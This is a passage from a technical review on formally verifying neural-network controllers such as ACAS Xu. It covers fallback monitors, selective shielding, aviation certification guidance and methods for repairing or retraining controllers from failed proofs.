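Testing the worst errors can reveal failures that random simulation misses. Lin and colleagues studied a rover that loses track of its position in the dark. They simulated 10,000 runs from every grid state with random errors, but the simulations missed many of the unsafe starting states that their method found. In a simpler rover problem, they compared their method with NNV, one of the tools from the ACAS Xu studies. The region that NNV couldn't prove safe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the region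 their method couldn't prove safe.

The weakness of this approach is that one error limit has to cover every state. A vision network may estimate distance well at close range and poorly from far away, and an image model can represent that difference. Geng and colleagues address this weakness by calculating separate error limits for different regions of the state space.

### How closely the images match a real camera

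None of these image models has been compared with a real camera. The training and test images all came from simulators, so the comparisons show only how well one model approximates another.

Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the closest image their GAN could produce. This test is useful for a safety proof because it can reveal images that the model leaves out. It showed that another image model had learned only the gaps between the runway's centreline dashes. However, the test used only training images, so it gives little information about other runways or weather.

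Akinwande and colleagues tested their models on simulated frames held out of training, using a score for how closely the structure of two images matches, where 1 means identical. Their colour model scored 0.82 and the GAN scored 0.49. The GAN may have been at a disadvantage, because its training data is unpublished and may show different scenes. For the greyscale version, the GAN behind the complete result scored only 0.45. Even a model with a high average score might never produce the one kind of image that would make the controller fail.

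The most important safety requirement is that the controller react to the generated images as it would to real ones. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) therefore compares the controller's commands and the resulting paths as well as the images. Its world model's paths were 1.2 to 50 times closer to the original system's than a GAN's were. But the model produces only one image for each state, so it can't represent changes in lighting. The paper does not transfer its proofs to the original system and leaves that for future work.

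Even an accurate model can stop being valid when conditions change. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes that the mix of images stays the same over time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate model of the vision network's errors for each environmental condition, because a single model gave imprecise results. Peper and colleagues use new data to calculate the probability that their old model still applies. In their tests, this probability was 65% to 78% in the original environment and zero in ten strongly altered ones. These are medians over all states, so the model could still be wrong in some states.

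A violation is easier to check than a proof. An engineer can reproduce the starting state and lighting in a full simulator or on a test track and see whether the car crashes. Checking a proved cell this way would require testing every starting state in it and every image the camera could record.

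## Switching to a fallback controller where safety was not proved

Clavière and colleagues suggested using their ACAS Xu map in flight. A monitor would look up each new encounter and switch to a more robust controller if the encounter began in an unproved cell. They did not build the monitor or say which controller should take over. Other researchers have built similar switching systems for collision avoidance and robot navigation.

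### Looking up an encounter

When an intruder crosses the 8,000-foot circle, the monitor would find the intruder's 80-foot arc and heading slice, then read the stored verification result. At one bit for each of the 12.7 million smallest pieces, the map would take 1.6 megabytes, about half as much memory as the networks. Reading it would take a tiny fraction of the one second between commands.

If encounters were spread evenly over the starting set, a 90.3% map would trigger the fallback in 9.7% of them. For real traffic, the rate is

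p₁(1 − c₁) + p₂(1 − c₂) + …,

where each p is the share of encounters that begin in a region and c is the coverage there. Suppose 60% of intruders come from the front left or front right, where coverage is about 75%, and coverage is 95% for the rest. The fallback would then act in 17% of encounters. If only 10% came from those two directions, it would act in 7%.

The map also holds for only one pair of speeds, 700 and 600 feet per second. It doesn't cover a drone flying at 690, so a strict monitor would switch to the fallback in almost every encounter. Dividing each aircraft's speed into ten ranges would require 100 maps. At 12 days each, computing them on the same machine would take more than three years, and coverage would probably fall because each proof would have to hold for a range of speeds.

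### Why the map does not help in the middle of an encounter

Every starting state on the map has the intruder 8,000 feet away and "clear of conflict" as the previous command. Five seconds later, the intruder might be 3,000 feet away with the ownship in a strong left turn, a state for which the map has no cell.

As long as the encounter follows the model, the monitor needs only one lookup, because the proof for a cell covers the whole encounter under the network's control. But if the intruder turns, or if the fallback flies for a few seconds and then returns control to the network, the aircraft may reach a state that no proof covers.

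The original analysis computed sets that could partly fill this gap. For each proved cell, it produced up to five boxes of states for each second, each with a command. From any state in one of these boxes, with its command in force, the network avoids a collision for the rest of the analyzed period. A monitor could store the boxes and check whether the current state is in one of them. In the worst case, the 1.3 billion boxes would take about 30 gigabytes, so engineers would have to merge many of them. The monitor would still have to treat any state outside the boxes as unproved.

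### Checking the network against the original tables

A monitor can avoid this problem by checking the network's input every second instead of at the start of the encounter. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) presents a hybrid controller that does this. It normally uses neural networks, but switches to an extract from the original ACAS Xu tables wherever a network's output might differ from theirs.

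The tables list a score for each command at the points of a grid. Damour and colleagues used neighbouring grid points as the corners of boxes and compared the network with the tables in each box. Suppose the tables give "strong left" at six of a box's eight corners and "weak left" at the other two. The box passes if the network can issue no other command anywhere inside it. If the network might also issue "clear of conflict", the box fails, and the hybrid controller uses the tables there.

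To find the failed boxes, they first ran DeepPoly, which overapproximates the network's outputs. It took about 15 minutes per design. They then ran two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided. This took another 48 to 63 hours.

The study covers aircraft at the same altitude, with the ownship flying at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. This gives 304,000 boxes. Covering all speeds would take 121 times as many, about 36.8 million. Damour and colleagues argue that slower aircraft mostly receive similar commands, but this does not guarantee safety at other speeds.

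Each failed box takes 24 bytes to store, enough for the coordinates of two opposite corners. An earlier set of networks needed 974 kilobytes for its failed boxes, which means about 13% of the boxes failed. Damour and colleagues then trained new networks on the entire table, because they wanted to copy it rather than generalise from examples.

The published sizes of the lists of failed boxes for the new networks conflict. Damour and colleagues give about 4 kilobytes for each of two designs, or about 170 boxes each. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites 162 and 39 kilobytes for the same study, or about 6,750 and 1,625 boxes. The fallback therefore covers between 0.05% and 2.2% of the boxes. At the same failure rates, the list for all speeds would take between 1 and 33 megabytes, far less than the 4 gigabytes of the full tables.

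The size of the networks is also unclear. Christensen and colleagues cite 122 megabytes for the design with six layers of 50 units. A network of that shape has about 13,300 parameters, so 45 such networks should need only 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per parameter.

The share of failed boxes doesn't show how often the fallback would act in flight. Beyond 10,000 feet, about 95% of the tables' commands are "clear of conflict", which is easy for the networks to copy. At very short range, the tables' scores for different commands are almost equal, so the networks pick the wrong command more often. The fallback would probably act more often in close encounters than the box count suggests.

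The hybrid design guarantees only that the controller agrees with the tables, so if the tables lead to a collision in some encounter, the hybrid controller may too. Damour and colleagues treat the tables as the requirement because aviation authorities already recognise them. The design also loses a possible benefit of the networks, which, according to Clavière and colleagues, alert the ownship earlier than the tables do.

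### A complete version for two open-source systems

Christensen and colleagues built hybrid controllers for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the open-source systems described earlier. They ran each network at every grid point, which is simpler than checking boxes, and stored the correct advisory wherever the network's advisory was wrong.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
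| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks (MiB) | 3.22 | 1.44 |
| Size of the stored corrections (MiB) | 1.54 | 221.40 |
| Plain table, one byte per grid point (MiB) | 2.05 | 34.8 |

The last row, calculated from the number of grid points, shows that a plain table of advisories would take less memory than the hybrid controller for these two systems. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 gibibytes that the full ACAS X tables need, but those tables cover many more states. Their search structure uses about 280 bytes per VerticalCAS correction, though 17 would be enough. They estimate that a compact format would shrink the VerticalCAS controller to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the plain table.

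A decision took 20 microseconds for HorizontalCAS and 46 for VerticalCAS on a desktop processor. Aircraft computers are slower, but the system has a full second for each decision.

The network's accuracy affects only the size of the system. A less accurate network needs more corrections, but the combined controller still gives the right advisory at every grid point.

Between grid points, the controller uses the advisory for the nearest one. HorizontalCAS has 41 values for the direction to the intruder, on average 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction by about 4.5 degrees. At 8,000 feet, that shifts the intruder's assumed position more than 600 feet sideways. The original tables interpolate between grid points, so the two controllers can give different advice there. Damour and colleagues' boxes do cover the space between the points. But Bak and Tran's backward search can analyse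 controllers that round their inputs, so engineers could use it to check whether this controller ever allows a collision.

### A shield that acts only in some regions

The original tables are a ready-made fallback, but most learned controllers have no earlier controller to fall back on. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a shield, a program that checks each action against a logical rule such as "never collide" and replaces any action that would break it. Checking every action is slow, so the shield is turned on only where the network hasn't been proved safe.

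The experiments used two navigation tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves through a simple two-dimensional space with obstacles, and in Mapless Navigation, a robot finds its way through an unknown area using its own sensors. The researchers trained more than 250 networks for each task and kept the best five. The five for Particle World had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for each.

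The preparation has four main steps:

1. A program called ε-ProVe divides the possible inputs into regions and tests random points in each. It labels a region safe if it finds no violations, and otherwise either splits the region or labels it unsafe.
2. An exact verifier, Marabou, checks the regions labelled safe and relabels any that contain a counterexample.
3. A clustering program merges neighbouring unsafe regions, of which Particle World has about 60,000 on average. The merged regions can include some safe inputs, which makes the shield act more often than necessary but doesn't weaken the guarantee.
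4. Another program constructs the shield from the logical rule.

For Particle World, the random tests took four to eight minutes per network and the exact verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours, on a cluster with 160 processors. Constructing the shield took less than three seconds.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Running time with the shield always on, compared with no shield | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
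| Share of decisions with the selective shield on | 29–45% | 1.3–62% |
| Running time with the selective shield, compared with no shield | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Time saved by selective shielding | 41–65% | 21–71% |

In Particle World, the always-on shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. If the selective shield changed the same actions, between an eighth and a third of its checks led to a change, and the rest confirmed that the network's choice was already safe.

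Looking up the regions also takes time. One Mapless Navigation network used its shield for 1.3% of decisions, yet it took 1.6 times as long to run as it did without a shield. The shield itself should have added only about 5%, so most of the increase probably came from searching the list of regions. Corsi and colleagues tried compressing the list into a logical formula, but this made the lookup slightly slower.

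Without a shield, the collision rate in Particle World was between 0.2% and 0.6%. The always-on shield reduced it to zero, and the selective shield should too, because Marabou checked every region where that shield stays off. For Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped Marabou to save time. The selective shield is therefore off in regions where random tests found no violation, but those regions could still contain rare violations.

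The shield can also make the robot less efficient, because it picks a safe action but not necessarily the best one. Building the shield requires a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave, and a rule that an expert can write in logic.

Their example rule concerns a single decision: the robot must not turn left if an obstacle is on its left. Such a rule can be enough for a slow robot that can always stop or turn away, but not for an aircraft, where an action can be harmless for the next second and still make a later collision unavoidable.

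### When is the combined system safe?

A fallback controller needs its own proof, covering every state in which it might take over. In the small loop from the first section, interval arithmetic proved all starts up to 3 safe, so the fallback would take over between 3 and 4. If it always issues the command −3, the next state is at most 1, which is safe. An equally simple fallback that always issues −2.2 fails, because a start at 4 leads to 1.8, above the limit of 1.5.

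From some ACAS Xu starts, no fallback with the same turn rates could succeed. Suppose the intruder appears straight ahead and flies directly towards the ownship. With the model's one-second delay, the aircraft pass about 485 feet apart, inside the 500-foot limit, even if the first command is a strong turn and the ownship keeps turning. They also pass within 500 feet if the intruder's heading is up to about 0.2 degrees to either side. A few of the unproved starts therefore lead to failure under the model. Avoiding these failures would require a sharper turn, a change of altitude or earlier detection.

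This example also shows why switching has to be fast. If the handover took one more second, the aircraft would pass about 315 feet apart, compared with about 690 feet if the turn could start immediately.

Measurement errors matter most near the borders between cells. Suppose the measured state in the small loop can be wrong by up to 0.2. A reading of 2.9 could then mean a true state of 3.1, which is unproved, so the network should keep control only for readings up to 2.8. Above that, the fallback takes over, and the true state could be as low as 2.6, so the fallback's proof has to start at 2.6 instead of 3. The network's proof also has to include the measurement error, as with the braking car.

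ACAS Xu cells are about 0.57 degrees wide in the intruder's direction and in its heading. If each measurement could be wrong by 1 degree either way, the true state could lie in any of up to 25 cells. The monitor should leave the network in control only if all of them are proved safe, so the fallback would act more often than one would expect from the coverage.

The model's assumptions also have to hold. The ACAS Xu proof assumes that the intruder flies straight, so a monitor could predict the intruder's position each second and switch to the fallback if the measured position differs by more than the sensor error. But the fallback would then take over mid-encounter, so its proof would have to cover states in which the intruder has already turned once.

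The cruise-control rule that Teuber and colleagues proved avoids several of these difficulties because it holds whichever controller issued the command. A monitor can check the rule directly, without a stored map, and apply full braking whenever the network's command breaks it. The car can switch between the network and full braking as often as necessary, provided the measurements are accurate and the brakes work as modeled.

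### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its requirements for learned components. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". It suggests authorities ask applicants where the limits of that domain are, what the system should not be used for, and whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions.

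The paper doesn't mention partial proofs. A proved region could provide evidence for part of the declared domain, but the applicant would need other evidence or a fallback for the rest.

EASA also wants operators to monitor systems after deployment for declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour. This is broader than a switch that acts during an encounter, but a log of how often the fallback takes over could help with it. A rising rate might show that real traffic no longer resembles what the engineers expected.

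The conference paper adds that the amount of evidence should match the risk and how much people rely on the system. For AI tools used by approved aviation organisations, EASA says formal qualification may be unnecessary if someone fully and independently verifies the outputs. A monitor that checks every command works similarly, but EASA doesn't extend this exception to controllers that steer aircraft.

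In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It would therefore cover networks that imitate the ACAS Xu tables but not networks trained like those of Corsi and colleagues. A draft of new guidance, which EASA (2026) released in June and opened for comment until 12 August, also covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present.

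Christensen and colleagues argue that their design meets several objectives in EASA's 2024 guidance. One objective requires a limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. EASA acknowledges that statistical limits of this kind are usually too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues instead check every grid point, after which the combined system makes no errors on the grid. This is their own reading of the objectives, and it works only because the network's output at each grid point is either correct or has a stored correction. A map with undecided cells could support the same argument only if a proved fallback covered all of them.

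The industry standard for machine learning in aviation, AS6983, is also unfinished. A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing it, and Christensen and colleagues still called it "forthcoming" in August 2026. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) applies an early draft to the hybrid ACAS Xu design, but describes this as a free interpretation that might not match the final standard.

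Damour and colleagues had already described how failed checks could support certification. Their assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a safety claim, has 120 elements. One of its claims is that engineers have identified the situations the network handles badly and dealt with each of them. The list of failed boxes is the evidence that they identified these situations, and the controller deals with them by switching to the tables. Damour and colleagues also compare the hybrid controller with the full tables in simulated encounters, in case matching the tables box by box is not enough.

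## Retraining and repairing a controller from its failures

Engineers can also use a failed proof to change the network itself, which a fallback controller leaves uncorrected. They can train it further in the regions where the proof failed, adjust its weights until known counterexamples disappear, or train it so that its reachable sets are easier to bound. The last method can make the proof succeed without making the controller any safer.

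### Removing forbidden commands from ACAS Xu

Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, repaired the ACAS Xu networks. Ten safety requirements apply to various subsets of the 45 networks. Each requirement gives a range of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. Of the 45 networks, 35 break at least one requirement that applies to them. The repair is a loop:

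1. Compute exactly which inputs produce forbidden outputs. These inputs form flat-sided regions on which the network is linear, like the counterexample regions of the vertical networks but without their safe parts.
2. At each corner of each region, measure the distance from the network's output to the nearest permitted output.
3. Add up the distances and adjust the weights to reduce the total.
4. Compute the unsafe inputs again, and repeat until none are left.

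Suppose a requirement forbids the first of the five scores from being the highest. At one corner, the first score is 0.5, the fifth is 0.4 and the others are lower. The nearest permitted output, about 0.07 away, has the first and fifth scores at 0.45 and leaves the other three unchanged. In one network with this requirement, the fifth score was usually the second highest, and the repair changed it the most.

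The small loop from the first section shows why one adjustment may not be enough. Its network computes −ReLU(x) + w × ReLU(x − 2), with w = 1 at first. Starting states above 3.5 lead to next states above the limit of 1.5, and the worst starting state, x = 4, leads to 2w. Lowering w to 0.8 still leaves starting states above 3.875 unsafe. Lowering it to 0.6 in a second round makes these safe too.

Yang and colleagues repaired all 35 networks. They compared their method with ART, an earlier one that trains against overapproximated output sets. The last two columns below show how often the repaired networks agreed with the originals on 5,000 random test inputs.

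| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest agreement | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with tighter sets | 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
| Exact repair | 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
| Exact repair that also penalises other changes | 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

An average agreement of 99.74% means that about 13 of the 5,000 outputs changed. The penalty for other changes helped only slightly, and part of that advantage may be because Yang and colleagues tried six settings for each network and kept the best.

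Exact analysis can be slow when a requirement covers a large range of inputs. Two of the networks have such requirements, and repairing them took one and two hours, compared with little more than a minute for ART. For the other 33 networks, the repair took 66 seconds on average, slightly less than ART.

The final check covers every requirement that applies to the network, so the repair can't leave a new violation of any of them. But each requirement concerns a single command, so a network that meets them all could still steer into a collision over many steps. Yang and colleagues did not test the repaired networks in whole encounters, so their results don't show whether the collisions that Bak and Tran found would still happen.

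### Extra training from unsafe states

The same analysis can supply new training data. Yang and colleagues applied it to a network that lands a simulated rocket on a barge. Under one of their rules, the network must not push the rocket further over when it leans 6 to 20 degrees to one side and isn't rotating back. In each round of retraining, they computed the states in which the network broke a rule and started a training run from each corner of these unsafe regions. They gave forbidden actions a penalty equal to the lowest reward in the earlier training.

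Three networks were each repaired five times. All 15 attempts produced a network that provably obeyed the rules, taking two to six rounds and 5 to 44 minutes. The average reward rose in 11 attempts and fell in four. For one network, it rose by 8.5% in one attempt and fell by 16.5% in another, so the effect on performance depends partly on chance.

### When the mistake comes several steps earlier

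Repairing a control loop may require changing a command earlier than the one just before the failure. If a car is 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second, no command can prevent the crash, so the repair has to change what the car did earlier. Kresse and colleagues built a repair method, ReachECO, that searches for the earlier command.

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into small blocks and issue one fixed command in each. It computes reachable sets forward in time until one could lead to a failure at the next step, then tries other commands for the states in that set. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for commands that keep the system safe for two steps, then goes back another and looks for three, and so on. Each successful search gives a list of acceptable commands for certain blocks. A solver then picks one command for each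 block to satisfy all the lists, staying close to the original controller where it can. ReachECO adds these corrections to the controller and resumes the analysis from the earliest step they affect. The process always terminates, and returns either a controller proved safe or "unknown".

Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with other repair methods on a cruise-control problem much like the one Teuber and colleagues used. Some methods received a list of the states from which a crash is unavoidable, and having this list makes the search much easier.

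| Method | Given the unavoidable crashes? | Proved safe? | Time (seconds) | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 | 8.2% |
| Retraining the same controllers on their failures | yes | yes | 25 | 96.9% |
| Retraining ReLU networks on their failures | yes | yes | 1,760 | 47.8% |
| Local patches for one ReLU network | yes | not checked | 88 | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, with full braking as the only correction | no | yes | 19 | 12.6% |
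| More trial-and-error training of ReLU networks | no | no | 47 | 41.4% |

The retrained controllers changed much more, even though their training data included safe examples of the original behaviour to discourage this. Further trial-and-error training was the least reliable method. None of the resulting networks was safe in every simulation, and some performed much worse than before. ReachECO's repairs raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

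The local patches come from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. Its method adds a small network that corrects the output throughout the linear region containing a counterexample. The patches made the smallest changes, but the patched network started out safer than the controllers that ReachECO repaired. It also had a structure that the verifier couldn't handle, so there is no proof that the patches worked in the control loop.

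ReachECO has so far worked only on problems with few state variables, and long searches take a lot of computation. It can save time by recording the states from which no command helps. On a smaller version of the cruise-control problem, this cut the average time from 163 seconds to 29.

### Why the whole starting set needs a new proof

Most weights in a network affect its output for many different inputs, so a change that fixes one cell can break another. Suppose the small loop must also keep its next state from falling below −0.2. The original network meets this limit everywhere. An engineer could fix the starts above 3.5 by changing the network's first term from −ReLU(x) to −1.125 × ReLU(x). A start at 4 then leads to exactly 1.5, which is allowed. But a start at 2, which used to lead to 0, now leads to −0.25. All starts between 1.6 and about 2.06 are now unsafe, and rechecking only the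 cell that failed before would miss them.

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, designed a method to repair a controller's failures without losing the safety already proved. They divide the set of starting states into cells and try to prove the controller safe from each one. The method then takes the failed cells one at a time and changes the network's weights at random, keeping changes that improve a score and occasionally accepting one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. A barrier term in the score discourages changes that would make the proved cells unsafe. Afterwards, the verifier checks the cells again.

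In tests on an underwater vehicle and the mountain-car exercise, the cells that had been proved before the repair could still be proved afterwards. The method repaired 81.4% of the failed cells for the underwater vehicle but only 23.5% for the mountain car. Lu and colleagues argue that finding one network that succeeds from every start may be impossible.

The method protects only proved cells and repairs only cells where a simulation has failed, so the repair could make a cell unsafe if it was neither proved nor known to fail. The second verification might then leave that cell undecided, as before, so the engineer wouldn't notice the change.

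The ACAS Xu coverage map took 12 days, so repeating the whole proof in each of six repair rounds would take more than two months. Engineers can save time by first simulating all the old counterexamples with the new network and running the full analysis only if it passes.

A local patch can also preserve part of the old proof. If the patch changes commands only in a known region, and the computed sets for a proved cell never enter that region, the controller behaves exactly as before from every start in the cell, so the cell stays proved. Ordinary retraining can change the network's output anywhere, so the engineer has to prove every cell again.

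### Making a network easier to prove

Two networks can issue exactly the same commands and still differ in how easy they are to verify. On the small loop's starting set, [0, 4], the network

u = ReLU(2 − x) − 2

always gives the same command as the original. But x now appears only once, so interval arithmetic finds the exact range of commands, [−2, 0], instead of [−4, 2]. The computed next states shrink from [−4, 6] to [−2, 4]. If the limit were 5, this would be enough to prove the loop safe in one step, whereas the original network gave a false alarm. With the limit at 1.5, interval arithmetic can now prove the cell [3, 3.5], which it previously left undecided. The starts above 3.5 still fail.

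In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) made an early attempt to train networks using reachable sets. Their controller steers a rectangular robot through two rooms joined by a corridor. They first trained the controller to imitate 500 safe paths, then divided the robot's positions and headings into cells. For each cell, they used interval arithmetic to compute a box containing every state the robot could reach in one step.

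If every box lay inside the safe set, the robot would stay safe indefinitely. Vlantis and colleagues penalised the network for any part of a box that didn't. The penalty for each box is the square of

∛(volume of the box) − ∛(volume of the part inside safe cells).

A box with a volume of 8, of which 1 is inside the safe set, gets a penalty of ∛8 − ∛1 = 1. The cube roots keep the penalty from vanishing too quickly when a box is thin. Over 50 rounds of training, the method gradually increased the penalty's weight relative to the original goal of imitating the paths. In each round, it also split cells whose boxes reached too far outside the safe set and merged cells that no longer needed the detail.

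| Controller | Fall in unsafe volume | Rise in training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, small cells | 84.6% | 7.2% |
| Three hidden layers, larger cells | 54.4% | 5.6% |
| Two hidden layers, small cells | 30.9% | 7.4% |

The unsafe volume is the total volume of the parts of the boxes that lie outside the cells known to be safe. It never reached zero, so none of the controllers was proved safe. The "grace" in the title refers to the bound that remains, which is that if the robot leaves the safe set, its first unsafe state must lie in one of those parts. The bound doesn't cover what happens after that first step. A smaller unsafe volume doesn't necessarily mean safer behaviour, because training can reduce it either by steering the robot farther from the walls or by making the network easier to bound.

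### The same task with two training methods

The navigation problem in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition tests how much a controller's training can help in verifying it. Sasaki and colleagues describe a robot that starts near the point (3, 3). It must avoid a square obstacle between 1 and 2 on both axes and be within 0.5 of the origin on each axis after six seconds. Its network reads the position, heading and speed every 0.2 seconds.

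The problem has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. The standard one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. For the other, the training program replaced each state with a set of nearby states and updated the weights using the whole set.

| Tool | Standard controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved in 411.6 seconds, with repeated splitting | proved in 2.3 seconds |
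| CROWN-Reach | proved in 134.9 seconds, with 640 subsets | proved in 22.5 seconds, with 25 subsets |
| JuliaReach | not proved | proved in 7.6 seconds |
| immrax | no entry | proved in 32.6 seconds, with 225 subsets |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the controller trained on sets. CROWN-Reach needed about 1/26 as many subsets but was only six times faster, perhaps because it analyses subsets in parallel, which helps less when there are few. The immrax result is again for a continuously updated controller.

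CORA and CROWN-Reach proved both controllers safe, so the comparison measures how easy each is to prove safe and gives no evidence that either is safer under the model. JuliaReach failed to prove the standard controller safe because of a limit in its analysis. The controller trained on sets might cope better with sensor errors or disturbances, but the problem includes neither.

The results also don't show why one proof was easier. The training may have produced a network with tighter bounds, or a path that leaves more room around the obstacle. Some of the difference could also be chance, since there was only one controller of each kind. Sasaki and colleagues don't report whether training on sets made the robot slower or less efficient, which engineers would want to know before using the method.

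### Should engineers retrain on undecided cells?

Clavière and colleagues suggested using their ACAS Xu map to generate new training data. But an undecided cell doesn't show what the network should do differently. These networks learn to imitate tables, so new examples from the cell would be labeled with the tables' scores. If the network already matches the tables' commands there, more examples are unlikely to help.

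A counterexample proves that something has to change, and it includes the sequence of commands that led to the failure. For instance, in the collision that the controller itself caused in Bak and Tran's search, the ownship's early right turn is an obvious command to correct. The same encounter can later be used to test the repaired network.

False alarms can cause needless changes to a network. In one example from Yang and colleagues, ART considerably changed an ACAS Xu network's outputs for two requirements that the network already met. They attribute this to the overapproximation, and their explanation is supported by the outputs staying closer to the original network's when the sets were tighter.

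Even so, a small change to a controller can be worth making in response to a possible false alarm. Kresse and colleagues tested a simulated car that avoided two obstacles in all 1,000 random runs, but whose proof failed at the third step. In 42 seconds, ReachECO changed the commands in 39 blocks and proved the car safe. The random runs almost never entered some of these blocks. The original commands there may have caused rare collisions, or they may have only looked dangerous because the sets were too large. In the spacecraft-docking problem, a controller that had passed every simulation needed changes in five blocks. Another failed in about a quarter of its simulated runs from the starting set, and its repair changed 3,309 blocks, less than 0.001% of the total.

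Retraining the whole ACAS Xu network to raise its coverage would be riskier. Many of the unproved cells may be safe encounters that last longer than the 20 seconds allowed. A network trained until those proofs succeed might learn to turn away from harmless traffic to end the encounter sooner. Coverage would rise without preventing any collisions, and the unnecessary turns could bring the drone closer to other aircraft. Extending the time limit and searching the unproved cells for real collisions would show which cells, if any, justify retraining.
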